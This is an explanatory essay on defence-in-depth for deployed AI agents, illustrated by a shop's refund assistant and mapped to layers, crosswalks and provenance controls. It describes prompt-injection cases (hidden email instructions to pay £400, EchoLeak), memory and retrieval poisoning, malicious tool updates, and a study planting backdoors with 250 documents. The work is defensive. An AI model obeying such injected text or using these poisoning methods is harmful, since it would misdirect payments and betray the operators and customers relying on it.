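# Defence-in-depth for deployed AI systems: assigning controls to layers and finding the gaps

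## Defence-in-depth and the parts of a deployed AI system

Defence-in-depth means protecting a system with several different safeguards, so that the failure of one is not enough to let harm through. Engineers use it where failure would do serious damage and they cannot make any single safeguard reliable enough to stand alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for layers of defence such that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) applies that principle to artificial intelligence (AI), on the grounds that AI systems are complex, fail in ways that are hard to foresee, and attract people who want to break them.

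An organisation that runs an AI system can choose from many controls, such as filters on incoming text, permission checks, spending limits, logs, human approval and audits. A control is any measure that prevents, limits, detects or corrects a harm, and many authors call it a "mitigation". A threat is a specific way harm can come about, through an attack or the system's own error. A layer is a group of controls that act at the same point or in the same way.

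### From trenches to software

Defence-in-depth began as a military strategy in which a commander sets up several lines of defence, one behind another, to slow the attacker rather than relying on a single strong line. *Defense in Depth*, by the NRC's historian Thomas Wellock, traces the name to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to prevent a breakthrough. The engineers who built the first plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, in the Second World War borrowed the metaphor. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and, finally, a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the people running it. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear work at Hanford in 1958, and Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy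 Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress in 1965.

Reactor engineers then turned the metaphor into a set of levels. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five, each of which takes effect when the one before it fails. Careful design and construction prevent abnormal operation. Control and surveillance systems catch it if it occurs anyway. Safety systems deal with the accidents that the designers foresaw, accident management limits the severe ones, and an emergency response outside the plant reduces the harm from any radioactive release. The advisers put prevention first because a plant behaves less predictably once it has left its normal state. They also held that having several safeguards does not justify running the plant with one of them missing.

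*Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) explains the engineering logic using the example of a ship. Four reasonably reliable engines are less likely to all fail at once than a single engine is to fail, however much care goes into that engine. Using engines of different types lowers the risk further. The review also covers some sixty years of nuclear documents and finds no consistent definition of defence-in-depth, a term writers had adapted to suit their purposes.

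The best-known picture of defence-in-depth comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to a 1987 sketch on a napkin. The nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes, and Reason put holes in them. Rob Lee later proposed the comparison with Swiss cheese, which Reason (2000) used in the *British Medical Journal*. Each slice is a barrier, and each hole is a weakness in it. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. The first planes in the sketch represented senior managers and their departments, whose decisions about training, maintenance and money affect every later barrier, sometimes through faults that stay hidden for years.

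The Swiss cheese model describes accidents well but understates the risk from attacks. Its holes "open and close at random" (*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*), and it emphasises chance rather than deliberate action. A fraudster looks for a hole in the first slice, remembers where it was, and comes back the next day to try the second.

### Two promises in one phrase

Computer security has had to plan for attackers from the start, and its version of defence-in-depth separates two principles that the Swiss cheese model combines. The US National Security Agency (NSA) describes both in *Defense in Depth*, an undated paper that cites a glossary of September 2000. Under "Defense in Multiple Places", an organisation protects several locations because attacks can come over the network, through an employee, or through a supplier who ships altered software. Under "Layered Defenses", it puts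 more than one mechanism between an attacker and the target, because even the best product has a weakness that someone will eventually find. Against altered software, for instance, the agency lists trusted development and distribution as the first line of defence and integrity checks on the running program as the second. It recommends that each mechanism present a different obstacle and detect attacks as well as protect against them.

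Defence-in-depth is meant to provide different controls for different threats, measured by coverage, and several controls for the same threat, measured by depth. A threat is covered if at least one control acts on it, and its depth is the number of different layers that act on it. Ee and colleagues make the same distinction between breadth and depth.

An organisation can have depth without coverage, or the reverse. Suppose a company installs ten filters on its incoming email and nothing else. All its controls against malicious email sit in one layer, and it has none against a dishonest supplier. A second company buys one control for each threat on its list, which gives it full coverage, but if any control fails, nothing else stops the threat it was meant for. Because money and attention are limited, adding a control for depth often means adding one fewer for coverage, and you can't see that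 trade-off from the number of controls alone.

Ee and colleagues describe an accident that shows how much depth can matter. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion. Because a single event can disable several controls, as it did here, whether layers fail together is as important as how many there are.

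### What a deployed system consists of

A language model is a program that, given some text, produces a likely continuation. By itself it can do nothing but write. The systems that organisations put to work surround the model with other parts, and a threat can enter through any of them:

- the instructions, which the operator writes to tell the model what its job is, and to which users add their requests;
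- retrieved data, such as emails, web pages and documents that the system fetches while it works;
- memory, meaning notes that the system keeps from earlier steps or earlier conversations;
- tools, which are programs that search, send, buy or pay;
- credentials, the keys and passwords that give those tools access to accounts;
- people, who write the instructions, approve actions, answer alarms and, as customers, supply much of the text.

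Such a system is an agent when it uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's work as a loop in which it takes in information, plans, acts, compares the outcome with the goal, and updates what it has stored. A small mistake in an early step can therefore grow into a large one later, often while no person is watching.

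A deployed AI system acts on the outside world through tool calls. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a payment tool, an order number and an amount, and software outside the model carries it out. Because the model doesn't make the payment itself, ordinary software, which follows rules exactly, can still block the request before any money moves.

Many applications connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. The supplier of a tool runs a server. The server sends the application a list of the tools it offers, with a name, a plain-language description and the required inputs for each. The application shows these descriptions to the model, forwards the model's tool calls to the server, and passes the results back to the model as text. Developers therefore do not have to write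 a separate connection for every tool, but an outside party writes some of the text the model reads and often controls the code that runs when the model makes a call.

In prompt injection, outside text that the model reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. The attacker doesn't need access to the system itself, only to something it will read. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. A crafted email could lead the assistant to expose confidential data without the user clicking anything. Qi and colleagues also point out that such an attack produces a misleading answer in a plain chat program but can trigger an irreversible action in an agent.

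### Why the model cannot be its own last line of defence

Models often recognise such tricks and refuse, but there are two reasons not to depend on this alone.

Before each step, the application joins the operator's instructions, the customer's message, the retrieved documents, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls into a single sequence of text, and the model generates its output from the whole sequence. Markers show the source of each part, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight. But the model only learns this weighting in training, and nothing in the system prevents it from following an instruction in an email. Programmers fixed a similar flaw in databases by sending commands and data separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

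Brauchler, in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, concludes that a model deserves only as much trust as the least trusted input it receives. In his example, a user asks an assistant with a purchasing tool about the weather. The weather service replies that it is sunny and adds an instruction to buy a hundred copies of a book. A second model set to watch the first has the same problem, since it must also read the attacker's words.

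The other reason is that refusals are statistical. Training makes refusal more probable in situations that resemble the training examples, and an attacker can look for one that does not. Even an unskilled attacker can benefit from repetition, since sending many emails takes little effort. If a model resists a certain kind of injection 99 times in 100, and attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. These figures are illustrative, and a better model would need more attempts, but the probability rises with repetition for any model whose resistance is imperfect.

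Brauchler goes further and says that every guardrail, his word for both filters and trained refusals, will be bypassed. He cites cases, including one in which an AI application exposed administrator passwords, but gives no rates. The cases show that guardrails can fail, but not that all of them will. His practical advice does not depend on the stronger claim. He considers guardrails useful additional protection and proposes testing the rest of the design by imagining that an attacker has replaced the model and asking what the attacker could do with the model's tools. If the attacker could do intolerable harm, the design relies on the model behaving well.

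The argument so far concerns attackers, but it also applies to accidental mistakes. If a model confuses two customers and is then asked to check its work, it starts from the same text that confused it.

### The refund assistant and its five threats

A shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer emails to say that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the email, finds the order, and looks up the returns policy in the shop's knowledge base, a store of internal documents. If the policy allows a refund, the agent makes a tool call through MCP to a payment service that another company runs. The service pays the refund, and the agent replies to the customer. No employee needs to see any of these steps.

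Even so modest a system can lose money in several ways. Five of them are enough to test a set of controls:

- **Threat A** is a set of instructions hidden in an email. Below the complaint, in white letters on a white background, the sender tells the assistant to pay £400 to an account of his choosing. This is prompt injection in its simplest form.
- **Threat B** is a false policy document planted in the knowledge base. It states, say, that customers may have a full refund without returning the goods. The assistant then applies the policy faithfully, and the policy is a forgery.
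- **Threat C** is a refund tool that changes its behaviour after the shop has approved it. The supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's server, alters the code so that some payments go elsewhere. The assistant's request may be correct in every detail.
- **Threat D** is a refund to the wrong customer through the model's own error. Two people called Martin write on the same morning and the assistant mixes up their orders. There is no attacker at all.
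- **Threat E** is a stream of small refunds over weeks, each valid by itself. Thirty claims of £12 a week come to £3,600 in ten weeks, and no single claim gives grounds for refusal.

A better spam filter might help against A but would do nothing about the other four. The controls the shop could use against them fall into four layers. Provenance establishes where the shop's models, data, tools and instructions came from and whether they have changed. Mediation checks each proposed action against a policy before the action takes effect. Monitoring records what the system does, detects problems and triggers a response. Governance consists of the owners, rules, reviews and audits through which the shop decides which other controls to have and finds out whether they work.

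## What counts as a layer, and how a control is assigned to one

Suppose the shop that runs the refund assistant adopts seven controls:

1. It runs only signed, fixed versions of its tools. The supplier signs each version digitally, and the shop's software refuses any version except the one the shop approved.
2. It labels every document in the knowledge base with its source, so that software can see who supplied it and when.
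3. Ordinary software checks each refund against the shop's policy before the request reaches the payment service.
4. An employee has to approve any refund above £200.
5. The system logs what the assistant does, and the accountant reconciles the log every day with the orders and the payments, looking for entries that disagree.
6. An alert goes to the accountant when one customer's refunds in a week pass a set total.
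7. One named person is responsible for the assistant and reviews every quarter which people and programs have access to it.

Depth is a count of layers, so the shop must decide which of these controls belong together before it can work out how much depth they provide. AI security researchers divide controls into layers in different ways.

### Four ways to divide the same system

The most literal method is to define layers by the system's components. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven layers. The foundation layer is the trained model, and the cognitive layer is its reasoning about the current task. The next three are memory, tool execution and coordination with other agents. The ecosystem layer covers what outsiders supply, such as software packages and MCP servers, and the governance layer covers logs and accountability.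 For each layer, Chu names an assumption that an attacker can exploit. For the memory layer, it is that whatever the system retrieves is reliable.

Chu divides by component because attacks with the same name can need different remedies. Two real incidents, for example, fall under the insecure plugins heading used by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. In one, an MCP server for the email service Postmark secretly copied messages to an outsider. In the other, a file in a software project made the coding assistant GitHub Copilot run an attacker's code. Verifying the server before connecting to it is a remedy for the first incident, and isolating what tools return is a remedy for the second. Neither remedy would have helped with the other incident, so Chu puts the first in the ecosystem layer and the second in the tool execution layer.

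The shop can use this division to see where each attack enters (A through tool execution, B through memory, C through the ecosystem), but not who can act against it. For example, Chu's controls for the foundation layer include further training of the model, which is no use to a shop that rents its model from an AI company.

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) instead divides layers by owner. Its six layers for systems built on MCP are the model provider, the host (the application around the model), the client software that handles the protocol, the server on which a tool runs, the network, and the registry from which operators obtain tools and updates. Under this scheme, fixing threat C is largely up to the payment company, because the altered code runs on its server. The shop cannot install a remedy itself and has to negotiate for one. But monitoring and governance have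 no layer of their own, so the policy check, the daily reconciliation and the quarterly review are all assigned to the host, although they act at quite different times.

Controls can also be sorted by the job they do. *The AI Defense Matrix* (Zeltser and Yu, 2026) does this in a table whose columns are the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Its rows are eight kinds of asset, including the model, its training data, the data it reads while running, and agent identities. In the row for data read at run time, protection includes defences against prompt injection, detection includes watching for tampered memory, response includes isolating a contaminated source, and recovery means restoring the database and rebuilding its index.

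That last column is empty for the shop, because none of its seven controls restores the knowledge base after someone finds a forged policy in it or recovers money sent to the wrong person. This gap would not have been visible in a list of layers that ended with detection.

Zeltser and Yu's matrix also has gaps. They include a row only if defending the asset requires AI-specific methods, and they leave everything else to an older Cyber Defense Matrix. Daily reconciliation is ordinary bookkeeping, so it has no obvious row, though it may be the only control that detects threat C. A filled cell doesn't show which threats the control acts on. For example, a filter for injected instructions and a check for forged documents both protect run-time data, but neither helps against the other's threat.

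The refund assistant's four layers are defined by the point at which a control acts. Provenance controls act before the system relies on a tool or document, mediation controls before a request takes effect, and monitoring controls once there is something to record. Governance controls act on the other three layers. The trade publication SC Media proposes a similar scheme with five control points: authority, input, output, governance, and authenticity or provenance. It has no control point for monitoring and instead marks each point as preventive, detective or both. It also uses "provenance" more narrowly than the refund assistant's scheme does, to mean establishing whether content is synthetic and whether its claimed source is accurate. Because schemes can use the same name for different things, anyone comparing two of them has to read the definitions.

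Dividing by point of action has drawbacks too. It doesn't show which component a control protects or who runs the control. The model's training doesn't fit naturally into this scheme, and a filter on incoming email fits badly because it checks neither where a message came from nor what the assistant proposes to do about it.

None of these works discusses a refund assistant, but their definitions are clear enough to place the seven controls.

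| Control | By component | By owner | By function | By point of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signed, fixed tool versions | Ecosystem | Registry | Protect | Provenance |
| 2. Source labels | Memory | Host | Identify | Provenance |
| 3. Policy check | Tool execution | Host | Protect | Mediation |
| 4. Approval above £200 | Tool execution or governance | Host | Protect | Mediation |
| 5. Daily reconciliation | Governance | Host | Detect | Monitoring |
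| 6. Weekly alert | Governance | Host | Detect | Monitoring |
| 7. Owner and access review | Governance | Host | Govern | Governance |

The same controls form four layers when grouped by component and two when grouped by owner, but the protection doesn't change. A vendor's claim to offer "four layers of defence" therefore means little until the vendor explains how it defined them. Grouping controls by when they act is most useful for counting the chances to stop a bad refund, because a later control gets another chance to stop it. Ownership is also important, so it is recorded separately beside each control.

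### From a threat to a control and its owner

Rostamzadeh and colleagues also supply a rule for deciding where a defence should go. They give each attack a primary defence, at the earliest boundary where someone can prevent it "with sufficient authority and visibility", and a secondary defence, which contains the damage if the primary one fails. They apply the rule by looking at trust and ownership, not at how often an attack happens or succeeds. It turns into a procedure of four steps:

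1. State the threat precisely enough that someone could check whether it has happened.
2. Follow it from its origin towards the harm, and stop at the earliest point where someone has both the authority to stop it and the information to recognise it. The primary defence belongs there.
3. Assume that the primary defence has failed, and carry on along the path to the next such point. The secondary defence belongs there.
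4. Name the person who can change each control and who answers for it when it fails.

The first step can follow the definition in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026), which counts a failure of an AI system as a successful attack only if there is a feasible path for the attacker, a stated assumption about what the attacker can do, an observable behaviour, and an organisational objective that the behaviour violates. "The assistant might be manipulated" includes none of these. Stated in full, threat A is that a person who can only send email hides instructions in a complaint, and the assistant requests a payment of £400 to an account unconnected with any order, which violates the shop's objective of paying only valid refunds. A threat without an attacker, such as D, needs an ordinary cause in place of the path and the assumption about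 the attacker.

The second step is harder because authority and information tend to come at different times. The shop has full authority to discard an email when it comes in, but doesn't yet know what the email would lead to. Once the money has gone, the shop knows what happened but can no longer prevent it. The best place for a primary defence is often between these two points.

In threat A, the shop could scan emails for white text, but an attacker can write the instructions as a plain sentence in the complaint. The shop can defend itself much better at the tool call, where the software between the assistant and the payment service can look up the order, find that the customer paid £35 from a different account, and refuse the request. This policy check, control 3, is the primary defence. If it fails, the employee who approves refunds above £200 may notice, but an attacker who asks for £190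 avoids that review. The daily reconciliation is a fallback in both cases.

Threat B can be stopped earlier, when someone adds the forged policy to the knowledge base, because the shop's software can check who is adding it and reject it. Source labels (control 2) are the primary defence, provided the software acts on them. A label of "unknown" prevents nothing if the assistant uses the document anyway. The policy check is the fallback, but only if it takes its rules from a separate copy of the returns policy. If it looks them up in the same knowledge base, it will read the forgery and approve the refund.

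For threat C, the primary defence depends on where the code runs. If the shop runs the tool on its own computers, it can compare the code it receives with the approved version, so control 1 is its primary defence. In the refund assistant, another company runs the payment service, and the shop sees only the server's description and replies. The supplier can change the code without changing either. The shop then has the authority to stop using the tool but no information that would prompt it to. The primary defence therefore belongs to the supplier, and the shop's first real opportunity to catch the change is the daily reconciliation, after some money has gone.

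Rostamzadeh and colleagues face the same difficulty with their version of threat C, which they call a rug pull. They assign the primary defence to the registry and approval stage and the secondary defence to the host. By their account, though, the approval stage covers only fixed information such as the declared interface, and the tool passes because it has not yet behaved maliciously. The approver has authority over the tool but no visibility of the malicious behaviour, so on a strict reading of the rule, approval is not a primary defence. It would be one if the malicious behaviour arrived in an update that the registry could inspect, so a threat that can happen in two ways may need two entries.

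The same steps work for threat D, the mix-up between the two Martins. The tool call is again the earliest workable point, provided the policy check receives the address the complaint came from as well as the order. If it receives only the order number and the amount, it will approve the refund, because the order is real and the amount is plausible. The reconciliation is the fallback, since it can detect a refund on an order nobody complained about.

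For threat E, the earliest point with enough information is a running total, so control 6 is the primary defence, but it is weak and has no fallback. A sensible limit would catch thirty small claims a week under one name, but not a fraudster who spreads them across thirty customer accounts and claims only £12 a week on each. The reconciliation would not catch this, because every refund matches an order and a payment. The access review covers who can use the system, not how much it pays out, and it happens only once a quarter, by which time the loss could be £4,680.

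| Control | Layer | Primary defence against | Fallback against | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signed, fixed tool versions | Provenance | C, if the shop runs the code | – | Technical lead |
| 2. Source labels | Provenance | B | – | Returns manager |
| 3. Policy check | Mediation | A, D | B | Technical lead |
| 4. Approval above £200 | Mediation | – | A and D, above £200 | Customer service manager |
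| 5. Daily reconciliation | Monitoring | – | A, C, D | Accountant |
| 6. Weekly alert | Monitoring | E | – | Accountant |
| 7. Owner and access review | Governance | – | – | Director |

The last row is useful even though the director stops no refunds. In the quarterly review, the director may discover that a former supplier still holds a working key to the refund tool, or that nobody has reconciled the log since August. The table also shows how much the shop depends on its accountant. If the accountant falls ill, the shop loses its fallback against three threats and its only defence against a fourth.

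### Controls that fit two layers

Some controls fit more than one layer. Chu lists human review under both tool execution and governance, and tool isolation under both tool execution and the ecosystem. There are reasons for each entry, but an organisation that counts the same control twice will record a second layer of defence that it doesn't have.

For the refund assistant, we can decide which layer a control belongs to by asking what it does about the threat in question, and when. The employee who approves a £400 refund acts before the payment, so approval is a mediation control, even though the director decided to require it. The log serves both the auditors and the accountant, but it helps against threat A through the daily comparison, so it counts as monitoring. A small change in design can move a control to a different layer. If the weekly total triggers an email to the accountant,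 it is monitoring. If the payment software refuses every refund after the total reaches the limit, the total is part of mediation, and the shop can prevent refunds beyond the limit but will also refuse some honest customers.

The problem is larger with commercial products. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe MCP-Guard, a program that checks messages between the model and its tools in three stages. It compares them with known attack patterns, then runs them through a trained detector, and finally sends uncertain cases to a language model. They classify it as scanning, run-time monitoring and isolation at once, and call the overlap "layered defense, not redundancy". That describes the functions fairly but overstates the depth, because all three stages run in one program at one point on the path, and a message that reaches the tool by another route avoids all three.

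A practical way to test whether parts are separate controls is to imagine switching one off. If the others still work and could still stop the threat, they should be listed separately. Otherwise they count as one control, even if the vendor's brochure shows them as several.

### Matching one catalogue of controls to another

Most organisations choose their controls from catalogues. Many must satisfy more than one catalogue, so they rely on crosswalks, tables that match the entries of one catalogue to those of another. The usual reference point is NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue from which US federal agencies select their security controls.

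In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) at the US research organisation MITRE use threats to match controls to parts of a system. MITRE maintains ATLAS, a collection of techniques that attackers have used, or researchers have demonstrated, against AI systems. They start with one of these techniques and identify which NIST controls address it in each of four parts of a system: the environment (networks, computers and storage), the AI platform, the model, and the data. Each risk must be addressed in at least one part. The guidance for the same control often differs between parts. For each threat, they also discuss the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls are applied. An assessor who already uses the NIST catalogue can keep the same process and change only the affected entries.

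"At least one part" is a standard of coverage, not depth. The four parts also fit the shop's returns policy poorly, because Kressel and colleagues define AI data as data for training and tuning models. Threat B must therefore go under storage or the platform, where an assessor may not think to look for it. Zeltser and Yu avoid this problem by giving run-time data a separate row from training data.

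Other crosswalks map controls directly to other controls, without linking them through threats. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes an AI Controls Matrix with 243 controls in 18 domains. For each control, Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists the NIST controls that address it, notes what is missing, and estimates as a percentage how fully they meet the requirement. The estimates average 74.4%, with 37 controls rated as fully covered (85% or more), 161 as substantially covered, 43 as partly covered and two as weakly covered.

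The figure of about three-quarters compares two documents, and would be the same if nobody had put a single control into practice. It does not mean that an organisation which follows the NIST catalogue is about three-quarters protected against the risks of AI. Open Security Architecture calls its weights "an informed estimate" of how well the aims of the controls agree, and did not attack any system to obtain them.

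Averaging also hides exceptions. Nine controls matched at 82% and a tenth at 6% average 74.4% too, and the tenth may be the one that a particular organisation needs. The AI Controls Matrix includes many requirements that any data centre would have, such as protection from fire and water. According to the crosswalk, NIST's controls are comprehensive for those requirements but have no equivalent for securing the model itself. Both kinds of entry count equally, so the ordinary requirements raise the average.

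Several of the explanations also do not fit the controls they accompany. The explanation for "Human supervision" is about reporting incidents to regulators, and the one for "Agents Security Boundaries" is about the infrastructure for training models. "Guardrails" has an explanation about threat intelligence, and "Model Signing/Ownership Verification" has one about personal data. The refund shop would turn to these entries first for its approvals, policy check and signed versions. It should not rely on them, whatever their percentages, without reading the two catalogues itself.

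A crosswalk still saves an auditor from asking the same question twice, and its notes on what is missing give a team somewhere to start. Taxonomies, such as the one of AI risk mitigations that MIT researchers published in 2025, help in a similar way by grouping measures from different sources under common headings. Measures under the same heading are alike in kind but may act on different threats, so a team has to use the four-step procedure to check this for each system.

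### Can one layer back up another?

The procedure takes for granted that a later layer can catch what an earlier one missed. Chu has a theorem that appears to rule this out. It uses two definitions. A control is *pure* if its alarm depends only on inputs from its own layer. An attack is *localised* if it leaves the inputs of every other layer unchanged, in the statistical sense that they follow the same distribution with the attack as without it. For a pure control in one layer and an attack localised in another, the theorem states:

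Pr(alarm | attack) = Pr(alarm | no attack)

The alarm depends only on the layer's inputs. The attack doesn't change the distribution of those inputs, so it can't change how often the alarm goes off. An alarm that goes off on 2% of ordinary days will also go off on 2% of days with an attack, so nobody can use it to detect the attack.

Read literally, this leaves no room for a secondary defence in another layer. Seven layers with one control each would be seven separate defences, providing coverage but no depth. Chu doesn't draw that conclusion. The same survey recommends controls at different layers, "each covering the failure modes of the others", and for a compromised MCP server it combines server verification with isolation and a log of tool calls. This advice is sound because real attacks seldom satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

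Most of the problem is with the term "localised". In the main text, Chu argues that something planted in one layer produces no observable change in another because each layer has its own kind of data, but this does not follow. The instructions in threat A arrive in an email, but if they succeed, the assistant makes a payment request it would not otherwise have made. The request appears in the log and the payment on the bank statement. A more careful version in the appendix makes the absence of any change part of the definition of a localised attack, which makes the theorem correct but nearly circular. Chu's criterion for telling layers apart has a similar effect, since it already requires that an attack on one layer be undetectable at the other without extra instruments.

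Chu considers purity a mild assumption, arguing that most deployed controls read a single kind of data. For example, a filter that measures how unusual a piece of text looks can't read the numerical form in which a memory system stores its entries. This may well be true of filters, but the shop's better controls read several kinds of data. The policy check reads the assistant's request and the order, and the reconciliation reads the log, the orders and the payments. Chu explicitly excludes such mixed controls from the theorem, along with attacks that spread over several layers, which the survey elsewhere describes as common among dangerous attacks.

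Limits on damage also fall outside it, because they need no alarm. If the shop never keeps more than £1,000 in the account from which the payment service pays refunds, it can lose at most £1,000 to threat C before someone tops up the account. The limit works without detecting anything, whatever the supplier's code does.

No control can detect an attack that leaves everything the control reads unchanged, and adding controls that read the same things does not help. Before the shop counts a control as a fallback, it should write down what the control reads and check whether the threat would change any of it. The daily reconciliation counts as a fallback only if the accountant compares the log with the bank's own statement, which the payment tool's supplier does not write. If the accountant uses the confirmations that the tool sends back instead, a malicious tool can confirm every refund and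 send the money elsewhere, and the records will still match.

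## Provenance: knowing where models, data and tools came from

Art dealers use the word "provenance" for the record of a painting's past owners. The refund shop needs a similar record for every model, tool and document its assistant relies on. For each one, the shop has to ask who made it, whether it has changed since, and whether to trust it.

A refund tool may really come from the payment company, unaltered, and still send money to the wrong account because a programmer there made a mistake or took a bribe. Cryptography can establish who released a file and whether anyone has altered it, but someone at the shop has to judge whether its maker deserves trust.

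### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string of fixed length that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. With a sound method, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. If the shop records a tool's hash on the day it approves the tool, its software can recalculate the hash each time the tool starts and block the tool if the hash has changed. The same check works for a page of instructions, a returns policy or a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

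A hash can show that a file has changed, but not who produced it. If the shop downloads a tool and its hash from the same website, an intruder who replaces the tool can also replace the hash. Digital signatures solve this problem. The supplier holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. It calculates the tool's hash and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, but only someone with the private key can produce it, so an intruder who alters the tool on the website cannot sign the altered version.

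The shop also needs to be sure that the public key it has is the supplier's. If it copied the key from a lookalike website, the impostor's files will pass verification. A thief who steals the supplier's private key can sign any file as the supplier.

Software engineers have long used these methods, which are less established for agents. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, and found that signing methods were mature elsewhere but only weakly integrated into agent research. The paper argues that MCP has made connecting a tool a supply-chain problem, because outsiders write and distribute the tools independently. Public registries already list tens of thousands of MCP servers.

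### Fixed versions and inventories

A correctly signed update may behave quite differently from the version the shop examined. Pinning a version makes the software run that release and ignore later ones until somebody approves them. Pinning the hash is safer than pinning the version number alone, because the supplier can change the code released under the same number. The shop should also pin the packages that the tool depends on, or an approved tool may fetch an unapproved component during installation.

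Pinning versions blocks security fixes as well as unwanted changes. An organisation that pins everything and never reviews those versions will keep whatever flaws they contain.

To know what to fix, the shop needs a list. A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a program, with the name, supplier and version of each. For an AI system the list has to go further, because a changed sentence in the instructions can alter an agent's behaviour more than a changed software package. Chu has published ABOM, a machine-readable format for agent inventories, with a program that checks whether an inventory follows it. For the refund assistant, even a short inventory is informative:

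| Component | Maker | What the shop can fix | What the shop cannot inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | AI company | A dated version, if the company offers one | Weights and training data |
| Operator's instructions | Shop | Hash of the text | – |
| Returns policy | Returns manager | Hash and approval date | – |
| MCP client software | Software publisher | Hash of the package and its dependencies | – |
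| Payment server | Payment company | The description of the tool | The code that runs |

An inventory doesn't stop anything by itself, but when someone announces that a component is dangerous, the shop can use the inventory to check whether it runs that component, and where. The inventory also shows that the shop can verify least about the model and the payment server, the two components that could do it the most damage.

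### Labels that travel with the text

Documents and memory entries change too often for anyone to approve each one as a fixed version, and an attacker needs to plant very few. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports that an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents for each question it targeted. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that used only ordinary queries to insert entries into an agent's memory and succeeded in 98.2% of attempts. An inserted entry does harm only if it influences a later decision, which may come weeks afterwards in an unrelated conversation.

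The remedy is a label that records who supplied a piece of text, when, and by what route. Software outside the model should store the label, because an attacker can forge one that is only a line at the top of the document.

The label also has to carry over to any notes the assistant writes based on the text. If the assistant reads the forged policy of threat B and stores an unlabelled note that customers need not return goods, the note looks like the assistant's own knowledge and remains after the forgery is deleted. The software therefore has to label the note with the sources of everything the assistant had read before writing it. The policy check can then block a refund based on a document of unknown origin.

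Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, built software that does this for groups of agents. It gives each version of a file or message an identifier based on its hash, and logs which agent read which version. If somebody later finds that an item is faulty, the software works out what else it has affected, or "tainted", with this rule:

taint(v) ⇔ v ∈ X₀, or there is some u → v with taint(u) and t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v)

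X₀ is the set of items known to be faulty, and u → v means that v used u. An item is tainted if it is faulty itself or if it used something that was already tainted at the time. Using a source before it became tainted does not taint an item.

One test of the logging software used a smart-home service in which an assistant had read a corrupted schedule. In the version with a late alarm, 15 of 81 tasks had already used the bad data by then, and seven wrong commands had gone to a lamp. Rejecting the schedule at that point let 13 more through, because the assistant's memory already held its contents. The software used the log to block all 13 and left an unrelated automation running. Some conditions were favourable, since the alarm identified the right source, every message passed through the logging software, and nobody was trying to evade it.

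Tainting also tends to spread too far. Software cannot detect which inputs a model used, so by default it treats all of them as used. In the smart home, which had one shared memory, every later answer by the assistant counted as tainted. If the refund assistant kept a single memory for all customers, one email from a stranger could cause every later refund to be labelled "unknown", and a rule against such refunds would block them all. A separate memory for each customer would keep the labels informative.

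### How few documents can plant a backdoor

A model's provenance includes its training data, which AI companies collect largely from the public web. Someone who publishes the right text there may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

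Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. They increased the amount of clean text in proportion to model size, and varied it separately in some extra runs. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

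The backdoor was simple and made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data, which for the largest model was 0.00016% (about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words).

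The same pattern appeared in poisoning attacks on fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to their effect.

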